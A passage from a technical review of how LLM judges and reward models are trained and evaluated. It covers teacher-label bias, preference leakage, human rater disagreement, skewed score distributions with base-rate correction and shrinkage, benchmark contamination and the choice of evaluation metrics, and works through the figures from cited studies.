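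But the untrained model hadn't learned the test labellers' scale either, and on two of the sets its scores were closer to theirs than the trained model's were. The training scores were also spread almost evenly from 1 to 5, which may not match the spread in the test sets, so the teacher's scale is only one possible cause.

The pairwise gains should also be discounted somewhat. An accuracy of 3.0% is far below guessing, so the base model probably often failed to give a usable verdict. Training raised the share of replies in the required format from 78.9% to 95.9%, but it also raised the judge's average bias towards length and position from 63.5% to 79.5%. On descriptions of molecule images, pairwise accuracy fell from 80.3% to 49.5%, a much larger drop from a base model than Zubiaga and colleagues found.

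Changing the labeller can also favour a different judge. LLaVA-Critic-7B had the best pairwise accuracy on all three sets, but a larger model from the same family supplied half of the reference verdicts, so some of the 7B model's lead may come from similarities between the two models.

### Preference leakage

Related models can also favour one another's students. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

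Let $W_{ii}$ be the win rate that judge $i$ gives its own student, and $W_{ij}$ the win rate that judge $j$ gives that same student. The judge's favouritism is

$$\frac{W_{ii} - A}{A}, \qquad A = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

and the preference leakage score averages this over the two judges. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

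With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a Qwen student. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage occurs in most pairs of models, but every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may simply favor similar answers, in which case swapping one judge for the other would change little.

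The score also depends on how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training answers. These figures are for Mistral students and the GPT and Gemini families:

| Relation between writer and judge | Preference leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Writer trained on the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9 |
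| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 | 2.8 |

The judges seemed unable to recognise the students they were favouring. When asked to identify their own students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. But a small BERT classifier could tell which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had learned recognisable patterns. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

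All these judges were prompted rather than trained. Li and colleagues' definition of leakage includes a judge trained on data from the writer, but their experiment tested only writers trained on data from the judge. It therefore doesn't establish that a judge trained on GPT-4's labels would favour GPT-4's students, though that is reasonable to expect. The effect might also be smaller for a trained judge. Students that learned from a teacher's verdicts through DPO had a leakage score of 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for those that learned to reproduce its answers. A trained judge also learns from verdicts, though often from written explanations as well.

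### Human raters who disagree

Human labels avoid a teacher model's habits, but people often disagree. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites agreement between raters of 66% in one dataset, AlpacaFarm, and 63% in MT-Bench. If there are two possible verdicts and each rater errs independently with probability $e$, then two raters agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 66% implies that each rater is wrong about 22% of the time, so a perfect judge would match a single rater on only 78% of pairs. A majority vote of three such raters would be wrong about 12% of the time. But some disagreements are differences of taste, where neither rater is wrong.

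A dataset with one rating per item hides all of this. The harm depends on how many people did the rating. If hundreds of people each label a few items, many of their individual quirks cancel out over the whole dataset. But if one person labels everything, as in Biskupski and Kleber's test, that person's quirks become systematic error, which a judge trained on the labels would learn.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that judges trained on human labels inevitably inherit the raters' biases and inconsistencies. The argument is sound for biases that raters share but weaker for inconsistency, because random disagreement averages out in training. A judge that learns the majority view could be more consistent than any of the raters.

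The same paper introduces Sage, a test of a judge's consistency that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The judge compares every pair among six answers to a question, in both orders, and Sage measures how often the second verdict contradicts the first. The results below are for the hard version, in which one model wrote all six answers.

| Trained judge | Base model | Contradictory pairs (%), base → trained |
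|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 → 49.0 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 → 75.7 |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 → 52.8 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5 → 64.3 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | Mistral-7B | 76.5 → 59.2 |
| Skywork judge, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 → 44.0 |

Five of the six judges became more consistent, but none came close to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 25.0%. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, since one that always picks the longer answer would never contradict itself.

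The researchers trace JudgeLRM-3B's decline to human biases in its training data, the JudgeLM dataset. In one example, the question is whether eating too many eggs can upset the stomach. The answer "no" gets 2 out of 10, while a rambling list of unrelated questions gets 4, though it eventually includes a correct answer with a reason. In another, two answers that suggest a title both get 10, even though the second continues into an unrelated poem.

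These labels do look faulty, but they came from GPT-4, so they are evidence about teacher error, not human inconsistency. They can't fully explain the decline, because JudgeLRM-7B became more consistent. The researchers suggest that the larger model is less affected by noisy data, which is possible, but the evidence is limited to one pair of models.

Sage's human baseline is not directly comparable to its figures for models. Twenty graduate students contradicted one another on 33.2% of the hard pairs, but different people judged the two orders of each pair. The 33.2% therefore measures disagreement between people, whereas a model's figure measures whether the same model judges both orders consistently.

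### Two problems in UltraFeedback

Someone inspecting the data found a fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of scored answers. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes how GPT-4 rated 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions. GPT-4 saw all four answers to an instruction at once and scored each on several aspects of quality. It wrote a critique of each answer in a separate prompt. The dataset also gives each answer an overall score.

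Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the winning answers by overall score and noticed that some bad answers had the maximum score of 10 despite highly negative critiques. Argilla narrowed the fault down to about 2,000 examples and reported it to the dataset's makers. For its own model, Notus, it stopped using the overall scores and picked winners by their ratings on separate aspects.

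The two thousand answers with faulty scores make up less than 1% of the dataset. An answer with a score of 10 will usually win its comparison, so the fault could have affected the winner for about 3% of instructions if each faulty score belonged to a different instruction. It was also more harmful than the same amount of random noise because it turned bad answers into winners. Argilla could confirm the fault because each score had a critique to check it against.

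Even if the scores were correct, there would be another problem, because many developers reduce UltraFeedback's ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following to one winner and one loser. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 random pairs with three other scorers. Two general reward models picked the same winner as the dataset in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety data did so in only 45.2%, slightly below chance.

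The general models disagree with a quarter of the labels, about four times the 6.1% error estimate for the same dataset, so such estimates depend heavily on the method. Many random pairs probably raise no safety issue, so a safety figure near 50% mostly means that the labels carry little information about safety. Even after carefully cleaning these labels, a developer who wants a safety judge would need labels that rate safety.

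## How the distribution of scores shapes a judge

A judge trained on correct labels can still score answers badly if some scores are much more common than others, because it also learns the label distribution, meaning how often each score or verdict occurs. The error depends on what the judge reports. If it reports the probability that an answer passes, that probability is inaccurate when passes are more or less common in use than they were in training. A judge that reports the most likely score may give nearly every answer the most common one, and a judge trained to minimise squared error scores good and bad answers too close to the average.

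Each problem has a partial remedy. But skewed training data cannot fully explain skewed scores, because several general models produce them without any judge training.

### When passes become more or less common

Suppose a judge outputs the probability that an answer passes. Bayes' theorem splits the odds of a pass into two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid x)}{P(\text{fail}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{pass})}{P(x\mid \text{fail})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})}$$

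Here $x$ is the answer as the judge sees it. The first factor is how much more often such an answer occurs among passes than among fails, and the second is the base-rate odds. If only the base rate changes, the first factor is the same in training and in use. Dividing one equation by the other then removes it:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{new base-rate odds}}{\text{old base-rate odds}}$$

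A judge might be trained on data where 50% of answers pass (odds of 1) and used where 90% pass (odds of 9). An output of 0.40 means odds of 0.67. Adjusting for the higher pass rate multiplies those odds by 9, which gives odds of 6, or a probability of about 0.86.

Without the correction, the judge fails every answer with an output between 0.10 and 0.50, even though those answers probably deserve to pass. If it accepts 80% of good answers and rejects 80% of bad ones, it is right 80% of the time at any base rate. But when 90% of answers are good, a rule that passes everything is right 90% of the time, and 69% of the judge's rejections are mistakes.

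The same rule works for a scale with several scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the general form, which multiplies each label's probability by the ratio of its new share of the data to its old share, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Pairwise judges avoid most of the problem because shuffling the answers makes each position win about half the time.

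In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) applied the correction to judges that predict whether a machine-learning conference will accept a paper. They trained these judges on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, although conferences reject most submissions. Correcting for the real acceptance rate cut the average gap between the judges' probabilities and the actual outcomes from 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

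The correction assumes that the original probabilities were right for the training mix. Classifiers are often overconfident, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that their outputs need calibrating before they can be treated as real probabilities. Konan and colleagues calibrated the judge by dividing its log odds by a constant fitted on validation papers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) shows that without calibration, the error stays the same size in log odds after the correction. If the judge in the example had given 0.20 when the right figure was 0.40, the corrected output would be 0.69 instead of 0.86.

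The correction also requires the new base rate. A conference can use previous years' figures, and in other settings a small labelled sample is usually enough. If 90 of 100 labelled answers pass, the standard error is 3 points. Moving the base rate from one standard error below the estimate to one above, from 87% to 93%, only moves the corrected output from 0.82 to 0.90.

The harder requirement is that answers of a given quality look the same in both settings. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls the case where this holds prior probability shift, and separates it from concept shift, where the relation between answers and labels changes in an unknown way. A stronger generator probably breaks the requirement. Its pass rate is higher, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to spot, so its failing answers no longer look like those in the training data.

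Konan and colleagues tested a judge trained on papers from one conference, ICLR, on a broader collection from arXiv. It correctly identified 78% of the rejects but only 50% of the accepted papers. When the researchers used labelled arXiv papers to lower the pass mark, the judge identified over 88% of the accepted papers but under 40% of the rejects. Accuracy did not improve because the judge was ranking the unfamiliar papers badly, and changing the pass mark does not change the ranking.

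### Collapse to the commonest score

Suppose 70% of the training answers deserve a 4 and the rest deserve a 2. The judge has one clue, which appears in two thirds of the 4s and one third of the 2s. If it has learned the probabilities perfectly, it gives these outputs:

| | Probability of a 4 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clue present | 0.82 | 4 | 3.65 |
| Clue absent | 0.54 | 4 | 3.08 |

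The judge reports 4 for every answer, even though its probabilities distinguish the two groups. It would report a 2 only if it saw evidence more than 2.3 times as common among the 2s as among the 4s. A judge can therefore give every answer the same score even when nothing went wrong in training. Reporting only the most likely score discards the difference between the groups, while the expected score, which weights each possible score by its probability, keeps it.

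Developers run into this with fine-tuned judges. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), which describes a recommendation system for the shopping site Taobao, reports that the human labels used to train its judges were severely imbalanced and that the results showed a "Majority Class Bias". *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on data with realistic label proportions did worse on the rare labels.

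A judge can also give a constant verdict for another reason. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, tested an 8-billion-parameter contrastive decision model, which chooses among candidate answers by comparing numerical representations of the text. On HaluEval, the model gave every item the same label, so its accuracy was 0.581, the score for always choosing the first option. A prompted Qwen3-8B scored 0.728.

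Nandakishore then trained new decision layers for the model on 10,000 preference pairs. The retrained model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs was 0.764, up from 0.623 for the released version, but on HaluEval it still gave every example the same label and scored 0.581. Skewed labels are an unlikely explanation, because preference pairs don't indicate how often texts contain hallucinations.

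The model's confidence suggests that it had no information about individual items. Because all its verdicts were the same, any such information would have shown up as higher confidence on the items it got right. The released model's confidence ranked right verdicts above wrong ones 49.5% of the time, about what chance would give. Unlike in the example with the clue, a base-rate correction or a different pass mark could not have helped.

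### Shrinkage towards the average

Some judges output a number and are trained to minimise its squared distance from the true score $y$. For a group of answers that look alike to the judge, the prediction $v$ that minimises the average of $(y-v)^2$ is the group's average true score. The less the judge can tell answers apart, the closer these group averages are to the average score of all answers.

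To see how large the effect is, measure the true score $y$ in standard deviations from its mean, and let $\hat{y}$ be the best prediction. Since $\hat{y}$ is the average of $y$ among answers that share that prediction, its covariance with $y$ equals its own variance. The correlation $r$ between the two is then

$$r = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y},y)}{\text{SD}(\hat{y})\,\text{SD}(y)} = \text{SD}(\hat{y})$$

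so the predictions have only $r$ times the spread of the true scores. If the relation is linear, the average prediction for answers with true score $y$ is

$$E[\hat{y}\mid y] = \frac{\text{Cov}(\hat{y},y)}{\text{Var}(y)}\,y = r^2 y$$

With $r = 0.6$, answers that score two standard deviations above the mean get an average prediction only $0.36 \times 2 = 0.72$ standard deviations above it. On a five-point scale with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, answers that deserve a 5 get an average prediction of 3.72.

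Shrinkage preserves the order of the answers, so it does not lower the correlation, but it matters a lot when there is a fixed cut-off. If the scores in this example follow a bell curve, 16% of answers deserve a score above 4, but the judge gives fewer than 5% a score that high.

A developer can restore the spread by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by $r$, but this raises the average squared error from $1 - r^2 = 0.64$ to $2(1-r) = 0.80$. The right choice depends on whether the developer needs the best guess for each answer or a realistic share of high and low scores.

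The usual correction, which fits a line to pairs of judge and human scores, does not undo this kind of shrinkage. A judge that minimises squared error perfectly is already right on average at every score it gives, so the fitted line does not change its scores. The method is more useful for a judge that is too generous or too harsh. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated a judge whose scores were off by 0.71 points on average. Fitting a line to 100 labelled examples brought the average to within 0.08 of the reference. With 1,500 examples, a flexible curve had a lower average error per answer than the line (0.320 against 0.359), but with 100 it did not. Morandi had built a curved distortion into the simulated judge, so the flexible method was bound to do better with enough data.

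### Balanced and natural training sets

Some developers avoid skewed labels by producing equal numbers of examples for each score, as Kim and colleagues did for Prometheus. They also kept the answers close to 200 tokens at every score, so that the judge could not infer the score from length. *Prometheus-Vision* (2024), a version for images, uses the same approach.

Real grades are rarely spread evenly. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) used clock drawings, which clinicians score from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. They wanted 100 test drawings for each score, but their test split of roughly 12,700 images contained only 97 with a score of 0.

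Konan and colleagues trained their judges both ways. The table shows the share of accepted papers each judge recognised minus the share of rejected papers it recognised, on balanced test sets. A large negative number means the judge rejects too readily.

| Training data | ICLR, page images | ICLR, text | arXiv, page images | arXiv, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | −9.2 | −34.5 | −43.0 | −49.8 |
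| Natural, with the pass mark tuned afterwards | −6.0 | +27.9 | −10.8 | +8.7 |
| Balanced | +1.8 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −1.6 |

Training on balanced data gave the most even-handed judges, while tuning the pass mark sometimes overcorrected. But a judge trained on natural proportions is not necessarily wrong to lean towards rejection, because when most papers fail, rejecting the doubtful ones gives the highest accuracy.

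With ICLR papers in their natural proportions, the balanced judge that read page images was right on 65.6% of them. ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, so rejecting every paper would have scored about 70%, though it would be useless for finding good papers. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, the balanced judge's acceptances were right only 47% of the time. Correcting the probabilities does not change these verdicts unless the developer also changes the pass mark, which Konan and colleagues chose to leave as it was.

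For a safety filter, false alarms may matter more than even-handedness. *TWGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a filter for harmful prompts from Taiwan. Training on natural proportions, with 7% unsafe prompts, gave a false-positive rate of 0.002, against 0.009 for balanced training. On the 665 test prompts, that is a difference of only four false alarms, one instead of five, and the filter trained on natural proportions also missed eight unsafe prompts instead of five. The natural set was seven times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balance.

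Balancing the training scores helps most when the rare scores matter and the judge reports only its most likely score. It harms a judge that is then used on answers with the natural distribution of scores, if nothing corrects for the difference. Suppose a judge trained on balanced scores gives a 40% probability to a score of 3 and 30% to a 4. If 4s are three times as common as 3s in use, 4 is the more likely score, but the judge will report 3. The even spread of ChartJudge-2B's training scores may have hurt its pointwise scoring in this way.

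Making the rare examples artificially brings another risk. An answer GPT-4 wrote to earn a 2 may not look much like one that earned a 2 because a weaker model failed. The base-rate correction would then no longer apply, because answers of the same quality would look different in training and in use.

### Skewed scores without judge training

General models often give lopsided scores before any judge training, and training on balanced data can correct this. Konan and colleagues' text model accepted 99.9% of the ICLR papers before training and 46.7% after it.

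Different models also use the same scale differently. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) had models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Qwen3 judges gave scores near 10 most of the time, while GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that one judge favored the score 4, and that changing the order or naming of the scores in the rubric barely altered most judges' score distributions.

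For the clock drawings, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet the scoring rubric, and trained several image models on clinicians' scores. All the prompted models avoided the ends of the scale more than the best trained ones did. GPT-5's scores were too close to the middle for 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for the best trained model. An error on a 0 or a 5 can only go towards the middle, so part of this gap reflects GPT-5 making more errors overall. The trained models are not language models, but the result is still evidence against blaming compressed scores on training alone.

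Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but is reluctant to give extreme scores. That fits the low end, where it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, but a 0 to only 2 of those that deserved a 1. It could evidently tell the two groups apart, but set the boundary between the scores in a different place from the clinicians. At the high end, the problem looks more like an inability to tell the drawings apart. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved a 5 and to 26 of those that deserved a 4. If it could distinguish them and were merely cautious, most of its 5s should have gone to the better drawings.

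Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-5's accuracy on answers scored 5 from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on answers scored 0. Removing the medical language, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered accuracy on answers scored 5 to 5%.

Examples in a prompt can also skew a judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt.

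| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA (%) | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accept, 3 reject | 58.0 | 64.0 |
| 2 accept, 2 reject (two sets) | 55.5 and 55.0 | 61.5 and 66.0 |
| 3 accept, 1 reject | 86.0 | 83.0 |
| Human consensus | 56.5 | 63.5 |

Examples skewed towards acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 percentage points above the human consensus, while examples skewed towards rejection did not lower it. With the skew towards acceptance, the judge wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected only 7.

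Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so examples that push it the same way have more effect. The table contains little evidence of this tendency, since with balanced examples the judge was within 2.5 points of the human consensus, usually below it. Alternatively, many of the rejected answers may have been borderline, while few of the accepted ones were. An equal push in either direction would then flip far more rejections than acceptances. The researchers did not record how borderline the answers were, so this explanation can't be tested with their data.

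The one-sidedness is also uncertain. The researchers tested each skew with only one set of four examples, which they used for both datasets, and the set skewed towards acceptance also had a different mix of question types. When the prompt contained just one example, the acceptance rate was 5 to 7 points higher with an accepted example than with a rejected one, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size. Balancing the examples takes almost no effort, so it is sensible even on this evidence.

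### Reweighting, ordinal losses and expected scores

Reweighting balances a training set without discarding anything, by making each rare example count for more. The cost is that the judge then depends heavily on a few examples. In a set of 1,000 answers with 50 fails, giving both verdicts equal total weight makes each fail count 19 times as much as a pass. A standard formula puts the effective size of such a dataset at

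$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx 190$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. One mislabelled fail now does as much harm as 19 mislabelled passes. A judge reweighted this way also needs the base-rate correction if its outputs are to serve as probabilities at the natural rate.

RecGPT instead collected examples of the rare labels from earlier rounds of labelling and favoured recent examples of the common ones. It reports better accuracy on the rare labels but gives no figures for this step alone. The method could create a shortcut if the rare examples are older on average, because a judge could then use signs of an example's age, such as a product that is no longer on sale, to help predict the label.

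Another remedy is to teach the judge that scores have an order. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, ignores this order, as *REAL* (2026) points out. When an answer deserves a 1, cross-entropy penalizes a prediction of 5 no more than a prediction of 2. An ordinal loss breaks the score into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether it is above 0, above 1 and so on. The judge's score is the number of questions to which "yes" is at least as likely as "no". Zhang and colleagues' best image model used this method and had an average error of 0.52 points, compared with 0.65 for a similar model that predicted a single number.

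Ordinal losses don't prevent collapse, though. Counting the likely "yes" answers gives the median of the judge's score distribution, and in the example with the clue the median is 4 for both groups. The method also requires a special output layer, so it doesn't suit a judge that writes its score as text. (A related option for such judges spreads each training target over neighbouring scores.)

Reporting the expected score is often the easiest change, because it requires no retraining. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) tested it on Mistral-7B judges trained on Prometheus's training set. The table gives the average correlation with reference scores over four tests. In the bottom three rows, the judge was trained on explanations written by an earlier version of itself, and it wrote an explanation before each score.

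| Explanation first? | Loss for the score | Score reported | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Cross-entropy | Likeliest | 0.488 |
| No | Squared error | Expected | 0.623 |
| Yes | Cross-entropy | Likeliest | 0.521 |
| Yes | Cross-entropy | Expected | 0.617 |
| Yes | Squared error added | Expected | 0.650 |

The third and fourth rows differ only in which score the judge reports, and this change accounts for about three quarters of the gain from the third row to the last. Prometheus's training set is balanced, so this benefit doesn't depend on skewed labels. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found in *JudgeMoE* that using the whole score distribution usually beats reporting one score.

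LLM judges can underperform partly because whole-number scores produce many ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the better answer a higher score in only 50.1% of pairs on a five-point scale. Two answers can both get a 4 even though the judge puts nearly all its probability on 4 for one and splits it between 3 and 4 for the other. *TrustJudge* (2025) shows that the expected score, which averages the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, can separate such answers.

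The drawback is that expected scores shrink towards the average, as predictions trained on squared error do, so a developer who switches to them should reset any pass mark. Chiang and colleagues' results don't show this drawback because they measured correlation, which doesn't measure shrinkage. Calculating an expected score also requires the model's probability for each score, which may not be available for a hosted model. Averaging the scores from several sampled judgements is a substitute that improved the judges trained with cross-entropy alone, but each sample adds computation.

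## How test design hides or creates a shortfall

A judge's score depends on the test as well as on the judge. A test can hide a real shortfall if it resembles the training data too closely or uses a metric that ignores the judge's usual mistakes. It can also create an apparent shortfall, for example by counting a badly formatted verdict as a wrong one. In several published comparisons, changing the metric or the mix of test items changes which judge scores highest.

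### What the test holds out

"Held-out data" can mean four quite different things:

| What is new in the test | Failure it can reveal | Failure it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Memorising particular answers | Remembering the correct answer to a training question |
| Questions | Remembering correct answers, or cues tied to particular questions | Reliance on the style or typical mistakes of the training generators |
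| Generators | Reliance on those styles and mistakes | Errors in the labels, if the same teacher labels the test |
| The whole dataset | Any of these, plus shortcuts and label errors specific to one dataset | Faults that both datasets share |

A random split of answer pairs often puts the same instruction in both the training and test sets. UltraFeedback has four answers to each instruction, which make six possible pairs. If a developer uses all six and puts a random 10% of the pairs in the test set, the chance that the other five pairs from a test pair's instruction are all in the test set too is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Nearly every instruction in the test set therefore also appears in the training set. To avoid this, the developer has to keep all the pairs from one instruction in the same set.

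Even a proper split by question can't reveal a shortcut that runs through the whole dataset. The ALFAgent judges used such a shortcut to score almost 100% on unseen tasks. The best check is to test on a different dataset, but the questions, generators, labellers and score distribution may all change at once, and any of these changes could cause a drop in performance. Running the untrained base model on both tests at least shows whether the new one is harder in general.

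### Contamination

Contamination is the use of evaluation data in training, intentional or not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several cases, including an overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. Researchers found these cases by searching for eight-word sequences that appeared in both the training and evaluation data.

The best-documented case among judges involves RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, trained two reward models on 80,000 preference pairs and took first place on its leaderboard. The benchmark's maintainers then told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test. The maintainers suspected that Llama-3.1-405B, which generated those prompts, had itself trained on the originals. Other training sets had the same problem:

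| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Matching training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 460 | 445 |

Retraining on the cleaned data raised scores slightly, from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger, although removing contamination should lower them. This alone is weak evidence that the overlap was harmless, because the cleaned set still matched 460 test prompts. But Liu and colleagues also removed every pair with a matching prompt, and the results hardly changed.

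This is probably because only the prompts matched. A preference judge has to learn which answer is better, and seeing the question in training helps little with that unless the training pair also favours the same kind of answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs conflicted with RewardBench's preferences. Prompt overlap probably matters more for questions with one correct answer, like those in the shelf-life experiments.

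Overlap in labelled solutions between training and test data is more worrying. Tan and colleagues note that the best reward models reach 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs. They suspect contamination because developers often train on PRM800K, a collection of labelled mathematics solutions from the same project as RewardBench's mathematics pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 chose the winner for some of RewardBench's hard chat prompts, which favours judges trained on GPT-4's preferences even if no test item leaked.

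A developer can also fit a benchmark without training on it, by repeatedly choosing the training data that produces the best score. After releasing their models, Liu and colleagues filtered their data further and reached 96.8%. They say it is unclear whether this reflects better judging or overfitting.

To reduce these risks, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new benchmark in which about 70% of the prompts are unpublished ones from real users. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. But the new test is also harder by design, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. The judge must pick the one correct answer out of four instead of two. If a judge is right on 93% of pairs and its three comparisons are independent, it picks the best of four only $0.93^3 \approx 80\%$ of the time. In practice the comparisons are related, so the format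 explains some of the drop, but probably less than 13 points.

### Four metrics, two winners

Suppose a person and two judges score the same ten answers from 1 to 5. The scores here are invented.

| | Answer 1 | Answers 2–3 | Answers 4–7 | Answers 8–10 | Correlation | Exact agreement | Kappa | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Judge A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | **0.85** | 70% | **0.52** | 0.3 |
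| Judge B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.51 | **80%** | 0.41 | **0.2** |

Judge A wins on correlation and kappa, and Judge B on exact agreement and mean error. Kappa corrects exact agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the judge gave out the same scores at random. Judge B gives nine 4s to a set with seven 4s, so $p_e$ is $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$, and most of its 80% agreement would have happened anyway. For Judge A, $p_e$ is only 0.37.

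Which judge is better depends on the use. If answers need a 4 to pass, Judge A makes no mistakes, while Judge B passes two of the three weak answers. If the developer wants the average score, Judge B's 3.9 is closer to the person's 3.7 than Judge A's 4.0 is.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out that correlation can mislead too, because a judge can correlate perfectly with people while being systematically harsh or lenient. If Judge A took a point off every score, its correlation would still be 0.85, but its exact agreement would fall to 30%. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports mean error and pass-or-fail kappa alongside correlation.

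The gap between agreement and kappa can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found average gaps of 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench, and attributes them to the benchmarks, not the judges. A little algebra shows that both matter:

$$p_o - \kappa = \frac{p_e\,(1-p_o)}{1-p_e}$$

If the two verdicts are equally common, $p_e$ is one half and the gap equals the judge's error rate. The gap could therefore be smaller on RewardBench than on JudgeBench just because judges make fewer mistakes on RewardBench.

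The paper's figures for MT-Bench are also inconsistent. It describes three balanced labels, with chance agreement of about a third, and says that 80–85% agreement then means a kappa near 0.48. Those inputs give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 requires chance agreement of 62–71%, so the labels and verdicts are probably much less balanced than the paper says. Its advice to report kappa is still sensible, but kappa is hard to interpret without the label distribution.

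For pass-or-fail judges, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the average of sensitivity and specificity, which doesn't change with the share of passes. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 answers break a safety rule:

| | Violations caught (of 83) | False alarms (of 917) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive judge | 63 | 133 | 85% | 81% |
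| More cautious judge | 47 | 69 | 90% | 75% |

The cautious judge has higher accuracy because safe answers are so common. Collot and colleagues call the sensitive judge the better one, and they have a good argument when the goal is to compare how often different models break the rule. The measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.61 for the sensitive judge and 0.49 for the cautious one. But a company that blocks every flagged answer might reasonably prefer the cautious judge, because the sensitive one makes 16 extra catches but raises 64 extra false alarms.

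Partial credit can also make a useless rule look good. Aegis is a benchmark of 600 conversations among AI agents, in which the judge must name every agent at fault. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a rule that blames everyone:

| | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Micro-F1 (%) | Exact set of agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 56.0 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 20.7 |
| Blame every agent | 37.8 | 70.2 | 49.2 | 1.5 |

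Precision is the share of blamed agents who were at fault, recall is the share of faulty agents who were blamed, and micro-F1 combines the two. The trivial rule ties GPT-4.1 on micro-F1 because its high recall makes up for its false accusations. Its recall is below 100% because some names in the labels match no agent in the conversation. Exact agreement separates the rule from GPT-4.1, but it is harsh, because naming two of three faulty agents scores no higher than naming none. It's safest to report both micro-F1 and exact agreement, alongside the trivial rule's scores.

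### When 89% of the labels are fives

Three experts scored each machine-written summary in the SummEval dataset from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including consistency, which means agreement with the source. The majority score for consistency was 5 in 89% of cases, so a judge that always answers 5 is 89% accurate on consistency.

This rule can also pass a more careful test. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 examples:

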